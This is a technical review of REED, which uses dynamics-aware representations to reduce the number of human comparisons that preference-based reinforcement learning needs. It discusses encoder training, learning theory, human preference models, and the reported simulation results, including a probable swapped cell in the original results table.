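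It is less clear how long the changes last. Step 3 copies weights from the prediction network to the reward model, and no step copies them back. Taken literally, this means the next round's copy overwrites whatever the comparisons changed in the encoder, and only the head carries over. Each round then fine-tunes a fresh copy of an encoder trained only on dynamics. However, the networks are described as "shared", which suggests that they use the same weights in memory. If so, the effects of the comparisons accumulate from round to round. Overwriting the encoder better protects the representation from a handful of labels, while letting the effects accumulate gives the labels more influence over it.

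### Encoding the state and the action separately

PEBBLE's reward network takes the walker's 24 state numbers and six torques as a single list of 30. REED can't use this design because its prediction target is the embedding of the next state alone, and PEBBLE's network would also need values for the six torques.

Using the action the agent took next would make the target shift with the policy, the problem that Acharjee and Ravindran avoided. In a reward model, the reward could then depend on how the agent currently behaves. Suppose the walker recovers from a stumble, and the current policy follows this with a smooth step where an earlier version followed it with a wild kick. The recovery had the same outcome in both cases, but the encoder would have to predict two different targets for it. A replay buffer makes this worse because many of its next actions come from much older policies.

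Voelcker and colleagues use a single encoder for state and action, and include the next action in the target. This works because their algorithm learns only from the current policy's behaviour, so the next action is always up to date. They also use the encoder to estimate the long-run value of actions, which depends on the policy anyway, whereas the reward for a step should not depend on it.

REED therefore encodes the state and the action separately, then joins the two embeddings in what Metcalf and colleagues call the *state-action fusion* network. The later layers are the same as PEBBLE's, and on the walker the two small encoders add only 570 weights. Metcalf and colleagues also ran this network without the prediction objective, to check whether the new architecture could explain REED's gains.

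### Training the encoder before asking questions

Between rounds of questions, the policy changes and the agent may do things it has never done before, such as taking its first upright steps. Segments of this new behavior are among the candidates for the next questions. If the encoder had not trained on upright walking, its features for these segments would be rather arbitrary, and the three reward models might disagree for that reason alone. Metcalf and colleagues train the encoder on the new transitions before the program decides which pairs are informative.

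A drawback of this order is that the heads were trained on the old features, which many passes over the buffer can change considerably. Some of the disagreement in step 4 may then come from this mismatch, which step 5 corrects only after the teacher has answered. Refitting the heads on the existing comparisons before choosing new ones would probably help and would add very little computation. In the first round, the heads have not trained on any comparisons, so their disagreement is unrelated to the task.

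REED trains a separate encoder for each reward model in the ensemble. Putting three heads on one encoder would take less compute, and the heads would still disagree, since many combinations of 256 features would fit a few dozen comparisons. Separate encoders add disagreement about the features themselves, though perhaps less than in PEBBLE, because all three train on the same transitions with the same objective and may come to resemble each other. The reward models would then agree more often without having learned more about the teacher.

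### Freezing, fine-tuning or joint training

REED alternates between its two losses. A simpler option is to freeze the encoder after prediction training and train only the head on the comparisons. Fifty comparisons then have to determine 257 weights instead of about 140,000, and they cannot damage what the encoder learned from the buffer. The fitting is also easier because, without the tanh, it is logistic regression on the difference between the two segments' summed features, a convex problem with no poor local minima.

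A frozen encoder may have discarded information the teacher cares about, and extra comparisons can't recover it. *Dynamics-aware Embeddings* (2019), which trains embeddings of states and action sequences on their outcomes, describes the trade-off between training a policy end to end and training its representation separately. End-to-end training optimises every component for the final objective, so no separately trained part can lose information the task requires. But when that objective provides only a weak signal, an agent with a poor representation may need many samples to improve it, while one with a good representation can quickly fit a simple function. A few dozen comparisons also provide only a weak signal, so this concern applies to reward learning too.

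*For SALE* (2023) keeps the benefits of a separate encoder while reducing the risk that useful information is lost. It trains the encoder only to predict the next state's embedding, and gives the network that estimates the value of actions the raw state and action alongside the embeddings. In a reward model, giving the head raw inputs would work less well if the head were linear, because a weighted sum of raw joint angles and torques can express very few preferences. A deeper head could use them better, but would have more weights to learn from the same 50 comparisons.

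Fine-tuning lets the comparisons change the features. If the teacher cares about a detail that barely affects prediction, the encoder can learn to represent it more strongly. With few labels, however, a network of this size can fit the teacher's answers in many ways that generalise badly. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which works with real robots, fine-tunes only part of its reward model. It starts from a pre-trained vision-language model with four billion weights, freezes the part that processes images, fine-tunes the rest and computes the score with one linear layer. It then keeps the version with the highest validation accuracy from the first 500 epochs. Choosing a version this way is hard with a budget of 50 comparisons, since holding out ten for validation would use a fifth of the labels and still give a very rough estimate of accuracy.

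Fine-tuning can also fail because the model barely changes. *Residual Reward Models* describes a reward model that first learned from demonstrations with a squared-error loss, then switched to comparisons at 400,000 steps. Its gradient immediately fell to nearly zero and the model stopped learning. The paper attributes this to the two losses producing gradients of different size and direction. Keeping the earlier reward and learning a correction on top of it worked far better. REED also switches losses on the same encoder, but its head never trains on the prediction loss, so the same failure seems less likely. Monitoring the gradient at each switch would be an easy way to check.

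*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* gives evidence for fine-tuning in a setting with a fixed dataset. Its networks first train without rewards, so that a single vector can specify a task. One can then use the preferences to select only this vector, or to adjust the networks as well. Adjusting both produced a smoother reward landscape and a task vector closer to those used in pre-training. An additional loss keeps the features of one network uncorrelated and equally scaled, to prevent fine-tuning from destroying the structure the method relies on.

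Joint training goes further and minimises both losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{comparisons}} + \beta\, L_{\text{prediction}}.$$

The prediction loss now restrains the encoder at every step while it adapts to the teacher's answers, but its weight $\beta$ has to be chosen. If $\beta$ is too small, the encoder over-fits the comparisons, and if it is too large, the comparisons hardly affect the features. *For SALE* tested a joint version for value estimation with $\beta$ at 0.1, 1 and 10. The average score varied by less than 20% on each of five simulated robot tasks, which suggests that the exact weight need not matter much. But those agents received the true reward at every step, and the prediction loss might more easily outweigh the signal from only fifty comparisons.

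The evidence on joint training is mixed in other ways. Voelcker and colleagues added a prediction loss to their value estimates and found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others. They suspect that the loss helps a network retain information when the reward signal is uninformative, which would favour using it when comparisons are scarce. Ni and colleagues argue that end-to-end training with next-embedding prediction can implicitly learn to predict rewards, and so might match training in separate phases. They assume that training reaches the optimum, and acknowledge that this ignores much of what happens in practice.

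REED's alternation falls between fine-tuning and joint training. It has no $\beta$, but the number of passes over the buffer plays a similar role, and the comparison loss is the last to change the encoder before each relabelling. Metcalf and colleagues did not compare their scheme with a frozen encoder or a joint loss. Judging by the number of weights alone, freezing looks safest at 50 comparisons and fine-tuning more attractive at several thousand, provided that the encoder has kept the relevant information.

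### Compute and tuning

Metcalf and colleagues list extra compute and time among REED's limitations without giving figures, but their settings allow a rough estimate for the walker. The buffer grows from about 9,000 transitions in the first round to about 190,000 in the tenth. At 20 passes per round, each of the three networks processes about 20 million transitions in total, which takes about 1.7 million gradient steps in batches of 12. The policy, by comparison, gets about 500,000 updates over the whole run, assuming one per step.

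Each encoder step processes only 12 transitions, however, while a policy update processes 512 through networks with more than three million weights in total. Encoder training adds only about 1% to the number of multiplications. It mostly adds running time, because a graphics processor gains little from parallel computation on such small batches. The added time is the same whether the teacher answers 50 questions or 1,000.

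Tuning is the more serious burden. The table gives the settings for the prediction task. SGD and Adam are standard rules for turning gradients into weight updates.

| Task and inputs | Learning rate | Optimiser | Passes per update | Batch size | Steps predicted ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and cheetah, states | 0.001 | SGD | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Quadruped, states | 0.0001 | Adam | 20 | 128 | 1 |
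| Button press, states | 0.0001 | Adam | 10 | 128 | 1 |
| Sweep into, states | 0.00005 | Adam | 5 | 256 | 1 |
| Locomotion, images | 0.0001 | Adam | 5 | 256 | 1 |
| Meta-World, images | 0.0001 | Adam | 5 | 256 (512 for sweep into) | 5 |

With state inputs, the learning rate varies between tasks by a factor of 20, the batch size varies by more than that, and the embedding sizes also differ. The image versions were less sensitive to their settings and all used the same learning rate. Metcalf and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers for PEBBLE and the other baselines, so REED had the benefit of tuning on these tasks.

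With a simulated teacher, trying another setting takes only computer time. With a human teacher, each full trial needs new answers, because a different reward model leads to different behaviour and therefore different questions. Ten trials of 50 comparisons each would require 500 answers, as many as REED is supposed to save. Engineers can do some of the tuning without new answers, by checking for collapse on stored transitions and testing how well a new encoder predicts old comparisons, but these checks don't show whether the policy will learn to walk.

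## Why fewer comparisons can be enough

If the encoder already supplies good features, the comparisons only have to determine how much each one matters. The case for dynamics-aware rewards therefore depends on whether features that predict the next state also help predict the teacher's preferences.

### Fewer numbers to estimate

Suppose the encoder is frozen and the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of its $d$ features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. Learning the reward then means estimating the $d$ weights in $\theta$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error in this case. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the difference between the summed features of the two segments, and let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that best fit $n$ comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the comparisons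 cover every direction in feature space, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta)^\top x_i\big)^2}\;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}.$$

The left side is the estimation error in a norm weighted by the covariance of the compared features. This is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two segments the teacher compared. The error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a model with a tenth as many unknown weights needs about a tenth as many comparisons for the same accuracy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by constant factors.

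The constant $\gamma$ reflects how little information an obvious comparison provides. If one segment is far better than the other, the teacher picks it almost every time, whether the gap in reward is 20 or 40. The bound contains $1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the largest possible gap. For 50-step segments with rewards between −1 and 1, that gap is 100, so $1/\gamma$ is about $10^{43}$. This makes the bound too loose to predict how many comparisons REED needs, but it still shows how the number should scale with $d$.

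Coverage is a more practical concern. REED's linear head has 256 weights and a constant term, which makes almost no difference when both segments have the same length. Fifty comparisons supply 50 difference vectors, which span at most 50 of the 256 directions, so the labels provide no information about at least 206 of them. Fifty comparisons can therefore be enough only if the features of real behaviour vary mainly in a few directions and the reward depends on those directions, which makes the effective number of unknowns much smaller than 256.

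The encoder's own weights also have to come from somewhere. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, analyse a method that first trains an encoder on $m$ unlabelled examples, then freezes it and fits a predictor to $n$ labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is at most of order

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_{\text{encoder}}/m}}_{\text{unlabelled data}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_{\text{head}}/n}}_{\text{labels}}
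\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad
\underbrace{\sqrt{\mathcal{C}_{\text{both}}/n}}_{\text{labels only}},$$

where each $\mathcal{C}$ measures how complex a function that part of the model can represent. As a crude substitute for complexity, take the number of weights. In REED's tenth round on the walker, $m$ is about 190,000 and $n$ is 50, which gives 0.9 + 2.3 = 3.2 with the unlabelled data and 53 without it. The absolute values mean nothing, and the ratio is surely too flattering, because neural networks often generalise well with far more weights than labels. But the formula does show what REED is trying to do, which is to pay for the encoder with transitions that cost the teacher no effort.

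This bound depends on what Ge and colleagues call an informative condition. Their framework allows each unlabelled example to include side information, which in REED can be the next state. In that case, the condition requires that perfect knowledge of the dynamics be enough to work out the features that determine the teacher's answers, apart from differences that the head can undo. Without such a condition, unlabelled data can be useless. In their counterexample, the inputs are standard random noise and the label depends on an unknown linear combination of them, so more unlabelled inputs don't help identify the combination.

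REED differs from the settings assumed in both analyses. Its comparisons also update the encoder, its transitions depend on one another, and its labelled segments come from the same buffer as the unlabelled ones. The theory more accurately describes reward learning with a frozen encoder.

### One label for many pairs

Dynamics can reduce the number of unknowns. For example, an environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 1,000 state-action pairs, but these pairs might lead to only 20 different outcomes. Suppose the reward depends only on the outcome, and a teacher makes 200 comparisons, each between two single steps chosen at random.

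The 200 comparisons contain 400 steps, so at least 600 of the 1,000 pairs never appear in any comparison. If the steps are chosen at random, some pairs repeat, and the expected number of unlabelled pairs is about 670. A model that learns a separate reward for each pair has no data for estimating the rewards of these pairs. But each outcome appears about 20 times. A model that groups pairs by outcome has to estimate only 20 rewards, and every label about an outcome applies to all the pairs that produce it, about 50 on average.

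| | Separate reward for each pair | Reward for each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | 1,000 | 20 |
| Average appearances in the comparisons | 0.4 | 20 |
| Fewest comparisons that could link them all | 999 | 19 |
| $\sqrt{d/n}$ with 200 comparisons | 2.2 | 0.32 |

The third row follows from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences. If the teacher has compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the answers can't show whether A is better than C. The model can rank two options only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Zhu and colleagues note that their bound reduces to this connectivity requirement when every option has its own weight. 200 comparisons can't come close to connecting 1,000 separate pairs, but 200 random comparisons will almost certainly connect 20 outcomes, even though about ten of them will uselessly compare an outcome with itself.

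The agent learns the grouping from unlabelled transitions. If the dynamics are deterministic, one visit to each state-action pair is enough. An agent that visited pairs at random would need about 7,500 transitions to see them all, which would be a tiny part of the walker's buffer.

Fewer comparisons can be enough because many state-action pairs lead to the same few states. If each of the 1,000 pairs led to a different state and similar states didn't have similar rewards, predicting the next state would not reduce the number of unknowns. The walker almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, so REED has to share labels between nearby postures, which works only if the reward doesn't change abruptly between them.

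REED's objective only partly encourages this sharing. In the walker network, linear layers compress the 256 features to five weighted sums, and the prediction loss depends on the features only through those sums. If two state-action pairs lead to the same next state, perfect prediction requires the five sums, taken as a vector, to point in the same direction for both pairs. The features may still differ in the other 251 or so directions, and the linear head can use those differences. Training may make them small, but the loss does not require it. A head that received only the predicted next embedding would enforce the sharing, but it would also ignore everything else about the state and action. Metcalf and colleagues' design lets the head use both, which is safer if the reward does not depend on the outcome alone.

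### What people judge

Metcalf and colleagues infer that people judge outcomes. In the example, this made the reward depend on 20 numbers instead of 1,000. Research on human preferences partly supports this idea, but it also changes how to interpret the function the reward model learns.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turn regret, a segment's shortfall from the best available behaviour, into a model of how people choose. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that an optimal policy would earn from state $s$ onwards. When the dynamics are deterministic, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

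$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, $V^*$ is −10 when the agent is ten steps away. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, but the first segment raises $V^*$ to −8 and the second lowers it to −12, so their regrets are 0 and 4. The standard formula uses only the summed reward, so it predicts that a teacher will be indifferent between the segments. The regret version predicts a 98% chance that the teacher will choose the one that approaches the goal.

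Another of their examples compares two cars near a brick wall. One is about to crash, and the other scrapes the wall while avoiding a crash. The first car has the higher summed reward because only the second has incurred a penalty so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the original, whereas preferences based on summed reward sometimes are not. Their regret model led to policies that performed the task better and needed fewer labels, a reduction unrelated to the encoder.

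However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. This is reasonable in a grid world, where the best route is visible, but much less so for a walking robot with six torques. The regret model is also harder to use because, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out, the learner has to model the optimal values again each time it updates the reward. The simpler summed-reward formula therefore remains attractive.

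If people do judge by regret, they consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. This strengthens the case for giving the reward model information about dynamics, but one-step prediction supplies only a small part of that information. The value of the car's last state depends on a crash that may be many steps away.

Regret also differs from a judgment of outcomes when chance affects the result. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even if the ticket wins. The full regret model subtracts the effect of luck and so penalises the purchase, while a teacher who judges outcomes would approve of it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training or the interface. In the walker, where chance plays no part, the two judgments give the same answer.

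### An advantage mistaken for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what a system built on the summed-reward formula, such as REED, learns if people judge by regret. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the return from behaving optimally from $s$ onwards. The *optimal advantage* is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other.

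The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its steps' optimal advantages, $A^*$. The preference formula therefore keeps the same form, with $A^*$ in place of the reward. The network learns whichever function explains the answers, so its output approximates $A^*$, although people usually call it a reward.

This would be harmless if the network learned $A^*$ exactly. An agent that always chose the best action would collect 0, the maximum, at every step, so the optimal policies would stay the same. The task would even become easier, because the agent could pick the action with the highest immediate score without planning ahead.

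Errors in the estimate can do more damage. If the estimated advantages around a loop of states add up to more than 0, an agent that treats them as rewards can gain by repeating the loop instead of finishing the task. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't rule this out, because adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the predicted preferences. This is less of a problem for the walker because its episodes always last 1,000 steps. A constant therefore adds the same total to every policy, and only errors that vary from step to step matter.

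If human teachers judge by regret, REED's features would have to support an estimate of long-run advantage. Features that predict one step ahead may not capture enough about later steps to do this.

### Steadier rewards and better questions

Metcalf and colleagues also expect training on the whole buffer to make reward estimates steadier. In the example with 20 outcomes, each outcome appears about 20 times in the first 200 comparisons, so another ten comparisons change its estimated reward only slightly. A model that learns each pair separately has arbitrary estimates for most pairs, and the first label for a pair can change its estimate a lot. These changes matter because the policy constantly visits new pairs, and PEBBLE relabels the entire buffer after every update.

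The argument holds when new behaviour leads to familiar outcomes, but when the walker first stands up, the outcomes are new too. Training the encoder on these transitions can give them sensible features, but no comparison has yet shown whether the teacher likes these outcomes. The encoder also changes from round to round, and theory doesn't determine whether the gain in steadiness outweighs this extra change.

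Better features could also help the program choose its questions. Zhu and colleagues describe a rule that picks the two options whose feature difference is least covered by earlier comparisons. With 20 outcomes, this directs questions to outcomes that the teacher has rarely compared. With 1,000 separate pairs, at least 600 have no labels, and the rule cannot identify which of them matter. REED's selection by disagreement is a rough substitute for this rule, since linear heads that fit the same comparisons can differ only where those comparisons leave the reward undetermined.

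Selection by disagreement didn't help PEBBLE on the walker. It might work better with dynamics-aware features, but someone would have to compare disagreement and random selection within REED to find out.

Shared features may offer more help against overrated behaviour. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions where an agent that maximises the best-fitting reward falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. When the data cover an option poorly, an unlucky estimate can make it look best, and the agent then chooses it. To counter this, they use a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the score of poorly covered options.

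PEBBLE has no such penalty, but its training loop can correct the mistake. The agent tries the overrated behaviour, the teacher sees clips of it, and the teacher's next answers lower its reward. This works only while the teacher is still answering, which is less than half of the run on the walker task. Features that group state-action pairs by outcome leave fewer options poorly covered by the teacher's answers when the questions stop.

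### When predictive features are enough for the reward

All these arguments assume that the head can express the reward using the encoder's features. Research on *low-rank* decision processes shows what this requires. In the definition used by Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, the probability of reaching a next state $s'$ has the form

$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu(s'),$$

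where $\phi$ and $\mu$ are each vectors of $d$ numbers. Now take any function $f$ of the next state. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s,a] = \sum_{s'} \phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s')\,f(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top \underbrace{\sum_{s'}\mu(s')f(s')}_{w},$$

which is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $w$ that don't depend on the state or action. This is a strong result. Features that capture the dynamics in this way can represent the expected future value under any policy, even though nobody chose them with a particular task in mind.

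But the long-run value of an action is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \phi(s,a)^\top w.$$

The second term is linear in the features, but the whole expression is linear only if $r(s,a)$ is too, and the dynamics do not guarantee that. Agarwal and colleagues deal with this by adding the immediate reward to the features. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume that the dynamics and the reward are both linear in the same features. A preference learner can do neither, because the reward is what it has to learn.

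The reward is automatically linear when it equals the expected value of some function of the next state, because the derivation above then applies with that function as $f$. The example with 20 outcomes meets this condition, and walking roughly does, since its reward depends on posture, height and speed. A penalty for effort does not, because two actions can have the same result but take different amounts of effort. Metcalf and colleagues' guess that people judge outcomes is therefore the premise that would connect dynamics to reward.

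Even for outcome-based rewards, REED has a weaker guarantee than low-rank theory. When the dynamics are deterministic, an exact low-rank description needs as many features as there are distinct next states. The example has at most 20, if each outcome is a state, but the walker has a practically unlimited number. REED's encoder learns to predict an embedding of 20 numbers instead of the full distribution over next states. Perfect prediction would guarantee only that the head could express weighted sums of those numbers. A reward that requires the robot to be upright and fast at the same time may not be such a sum. The encoder's three hidden layers could still compute a suitable feature, but the prediction objective doesn't ensure that they will.

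The theory also requires the learned dynamics to be accurate everywhere a policy could reach. *FLAMBE* explores deliberately to achieve this, and the number of samples its guarantee requires grows with the 22nd power of the episode length. REED instead trains on whatever data its policies collect.

If people judge by regret, linearity is even harder to achieve. $V^*$ is the maximum of $Q^*$ over actions, so it is generally not linear in the features even when $Q^*$ is. A linear head could then rank the actions in a single state correctly and still misjudge segments that pass through different states.

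### Why the advantage should fade

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a bound that separates errors due to scarce labels from errors due to a wrong model of the dynamics. In their setting, the agent can't observe the state directly. It uses a learned model to estimate how likely each state is, builds features from those estimates, and fits a linear reward to comparisons. If $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the state estimates, the error in the reward weights is at most of order

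$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}}_{\text{too few comparisons}} \;+\; \underbrace{c\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}}_{\text{wrong dynamics model}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\rho$ plays the same part as $\gamma$ above. The second term combines the effect of the wrong features with that of a regularisation needed to keep the estimate stable.

More comparisons reduce the first term but do not directly reduce the second. Once $N$ is on the order of $1/\varepsilon$, times constants that include the number of features, the two terms are about equal and further labels improve the bound very little. A better dynamics model raises this threshold, which doubles when $\varepsilon$ is halved.

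Zolnouri and Cayci did not analyse REED, and their result is an upper bound, so the actual error can be smaller. The walker's state is fully visible, but REED's features can still be wrong if they omit something the reward depends on. The consequence is similar if the encoder is frozen. Jin and colleagues find the same pattern for agents that observe their rewards. If the dynamics are only approximately linear in the features, part of the average loss per step shrinks with experience and part remains.

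*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers chatbot reward models, without reference to dynamics, and splits their excess loss exactly into two parts. One part comes from distinctions that the features discard, and more labels cannot reduce it. For example, if two options have identical features, any head predicts a 50% chance that people prefer either one. If people in fact prefer one of them 90% of the time, this error adds 0.37 to the cross-entropy per comparison.

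The other part comes from preferences that no single reward can explain, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. These cycles can arise when people with different tastes give the answers. Richer features can expose more cycles and so increase this part. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, an intermediate number of features often gave the lowest loss. A single teacher who answers from a consistent reward produces no cycles, so only the discarded information matters for REED's simulated teachers.

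These results suggest a simple model of how REED's advantage should change with $n$. Suppose a dynamics-aware reward has error $\sqrt{d/n} + b$, where $b$ is the error due to its features, and an ordinary reward model has error $\sqrt{D/n}$, with $D$ larger than $d$. The table uses $d = 20$ and $D = 1{,}000$ from the example and assumes $b = 0.3$.

| Comparisons | Ordinary model | Dynamics-aware, $b = 0$ | Dynamics-aware, $b = 0.3$ |
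|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 20,000 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The absolute gap shrinks in both cases, because the ordinary model has more error left to remove. The gap never closes if the features are perfect, but if they are imperfect, the ordinary model catches up at $n = (\sqrt{D}-\sqrt{d})^2/b^2$, about 8,200 comparisons here, and then does better. If $b$ were 0.1, catching up would take about 74,000 comparisons. A representation that is an excellent choice when comparisons are scarce can therefore be a poor one for the same task when there are many.

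Fine-tuning should lessen this effect. REED's comparison loss also changes the encoder, so with enough labels the features can recover what prediction training left out, and $b$ should fall. The two methods would then converge instead of crossing. How well this works depends on whether the encoder changes persist between rounds, which is unclear from Metcalf and colleagues' algorithm. An extra objective can also hinder learning once labels are plentiful. Voelcker and colleagues suspect this of their own prediction loss when the reward signal is already sufficient.

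The measured advantage should also shrink because researchers score the policy rather than the reward model, and a policy needs only a reward that ranks behaviours well enough. Once both reward models are accurate enough for the robot to learn to walk, further differences in accuracy may have little effect on the return.

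## What the REED experiments found

Metcalf and colleagues tested REED only in simulation. With 50 comparisons, it clearly beat PEBBLE on walking and running robots, and on two of the three robots the gap nearly closed as the number of comparisons increased. On the robot arm, the gains were smaller, and one control experiment suggests they came mostly from the new network architecture, with little or no help from predicting the next state.

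### Tasks, teachers and rival methods

The reward model received either state vectors or images of 50 by 50 pixels. The experiments with state vectors covered five tasks (the walker, the quadruped, the cheetah, button press and sweep into). The image experiments added four arm tasks (opening a drawer, closing a drawer, opening a window and opening a door). Budgets ranged from 50 to 1,000 comparisons for locomotion, with an extra setting of 2,000 for the quadruped, and from 2,500 to 20,000 for the arm.

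Agents trained for 500,000 steps, or a million on the quadruped and sweep-into tasks. Metcalf and colleagues ran every setting with ten random seeds. They used all six simulated teachers with state vectors, but only the oracle with images. Scores are normalised returns averaged over the ten runs, with the oracle as teacher unless stated otherwise.

Besides PEBBLE and PrefPPO, REED had three rivals that extend PEBBLE in other ways. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes all three:

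- **SURF** runs the reward model on unlabelled segments and treats its predictions as extra labels. It also crops segments to get more training examples.
- **RUNE** changes how the agent explores. The agent earns a bonus for behaviour on which the ensemble of reward models disagrees.
- **MRN** (Meta-Reward-Net) takes into account how well the critic, the network that estimates the long-run value of actions, does on the comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues worry that this might let the policy bias the reward it is supposed to learn from.

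SURF is the most informative rival, because it also uses unlabelled experience but learns nothing about dynamics from it.

### Results from state vectors

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 (see below) | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.31 or 0.83 |
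| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Button press | 2,500 | 0.37 | collapsed | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 0.66 | collapsed | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep into | 2,500 | 0.15 | collapsed | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | 0.28 | collapsed | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

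The improvements at 50 comparisons are too large to be luck. Judging by the standard deviations over ten runs, the walker's rise from 0.21 to 0.66 is more than five standard errors, and the cheetah's rise from 0.35 to 0.70 is nearly four. At 500 comparisons, the cheetah's rise from 0.86 to 0.94 is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

Individual runs vary a lot, though. The cheetah's scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so a run one standard deviation below average scores 0.42, not much better than PEBBLE's average. Someone training a single robot with 50 answers gets only one run, and its score could be far from the average.

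With 50 comparisons, SURF achieved more than half of REED's improvement over PEBBLE on the walker and the cheetah. Much of the benefit therefore seems available to any method that uses unlabelled data sensibly. But SURF was much less reliable, scoring 0.56 on the cheetah with 500 comparisons, far below plain PEBBLE. RUNE hardly differed from PEBBLE at 50 comparisons, perhaps because disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to exploration when all of them are still bad.

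The quadruped row needs a correction. In both the arXiv and conference versions, the main table gives contrastive REED a score of 0.31 with 50 comparisons and MRN a score of 0.83. But the detailed results at the back of both versions give contrastive REED 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.12, the same two numbers printed for MRN. The abstract also gives 83% as REED's result.

The most likely explanation is that somebody swapped two cells. MRN's true score would then be 0.31, although no other table confirms this. The swap matters for the overall ranking because the averages over all ten rows include both cells. Metcalf and colleagues report averages of 0.64 for contrastive REED and 0.57 for MRN, which become 0.69 and 0.52 when the cells are exchanged. The printed table contradicts their statement that REED consistently beats SURF, RUNE and MRN on locomotion. The corrected table supports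 it, except that RUNE and MRN tie with REED on the quadruped at 500 comparisons.

### Do 50 comparisons match 500?

Metcalf and colleagues state in their abstract that, on all three locomotion tasks, REED with 50 comparisons performs as well as existing approaches with 500. Readers can check this claim against the paper's detailed results, which the table shows for the contrastive version of REED.

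| Comparisons | Walker, PEBBLE | Walker, REED | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, REED | Cheetah, PEBBLE | Cheetah, REED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
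| 2,000 | – | – | 0.94 | 1.30 | – | – |

The claim holds on the quadruped, where REED's 0.83 with 50 comparisons is well above PEBBLE's 0.56 with 500. The distillation version's 0.65 is also higher than PEBBLE's result.

On the walker, the better version of REED scored 0.66 with 50 comparisons, while PEBBLE scored 0.59 with 250 and 0.74 with 500. PEBBLE would therefore need somewhere between 300 and 400 comparisons to match REED, or six to seven times as many. The gap is wider on the cheetah, where REED scored 0.70 with 50 comparisons and PEBBLE scored 0.86 with 500. PEBBLE reached 0.71 there with only 200 comparisons, four times as many as REED used.

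The saving also depends on how good the policy needs to be. To match PEBBLE's 0.74 on the walker, REED needed fewer than 100 comparisons. To match PEBBLE's 0.86 on the cheetah, it needed between 200 and 500, so the saving drops to a factor of 2.5 at best. "Ten times fewer comparisons" is fair for the quadruped but optimistic for the walker and cheetah.

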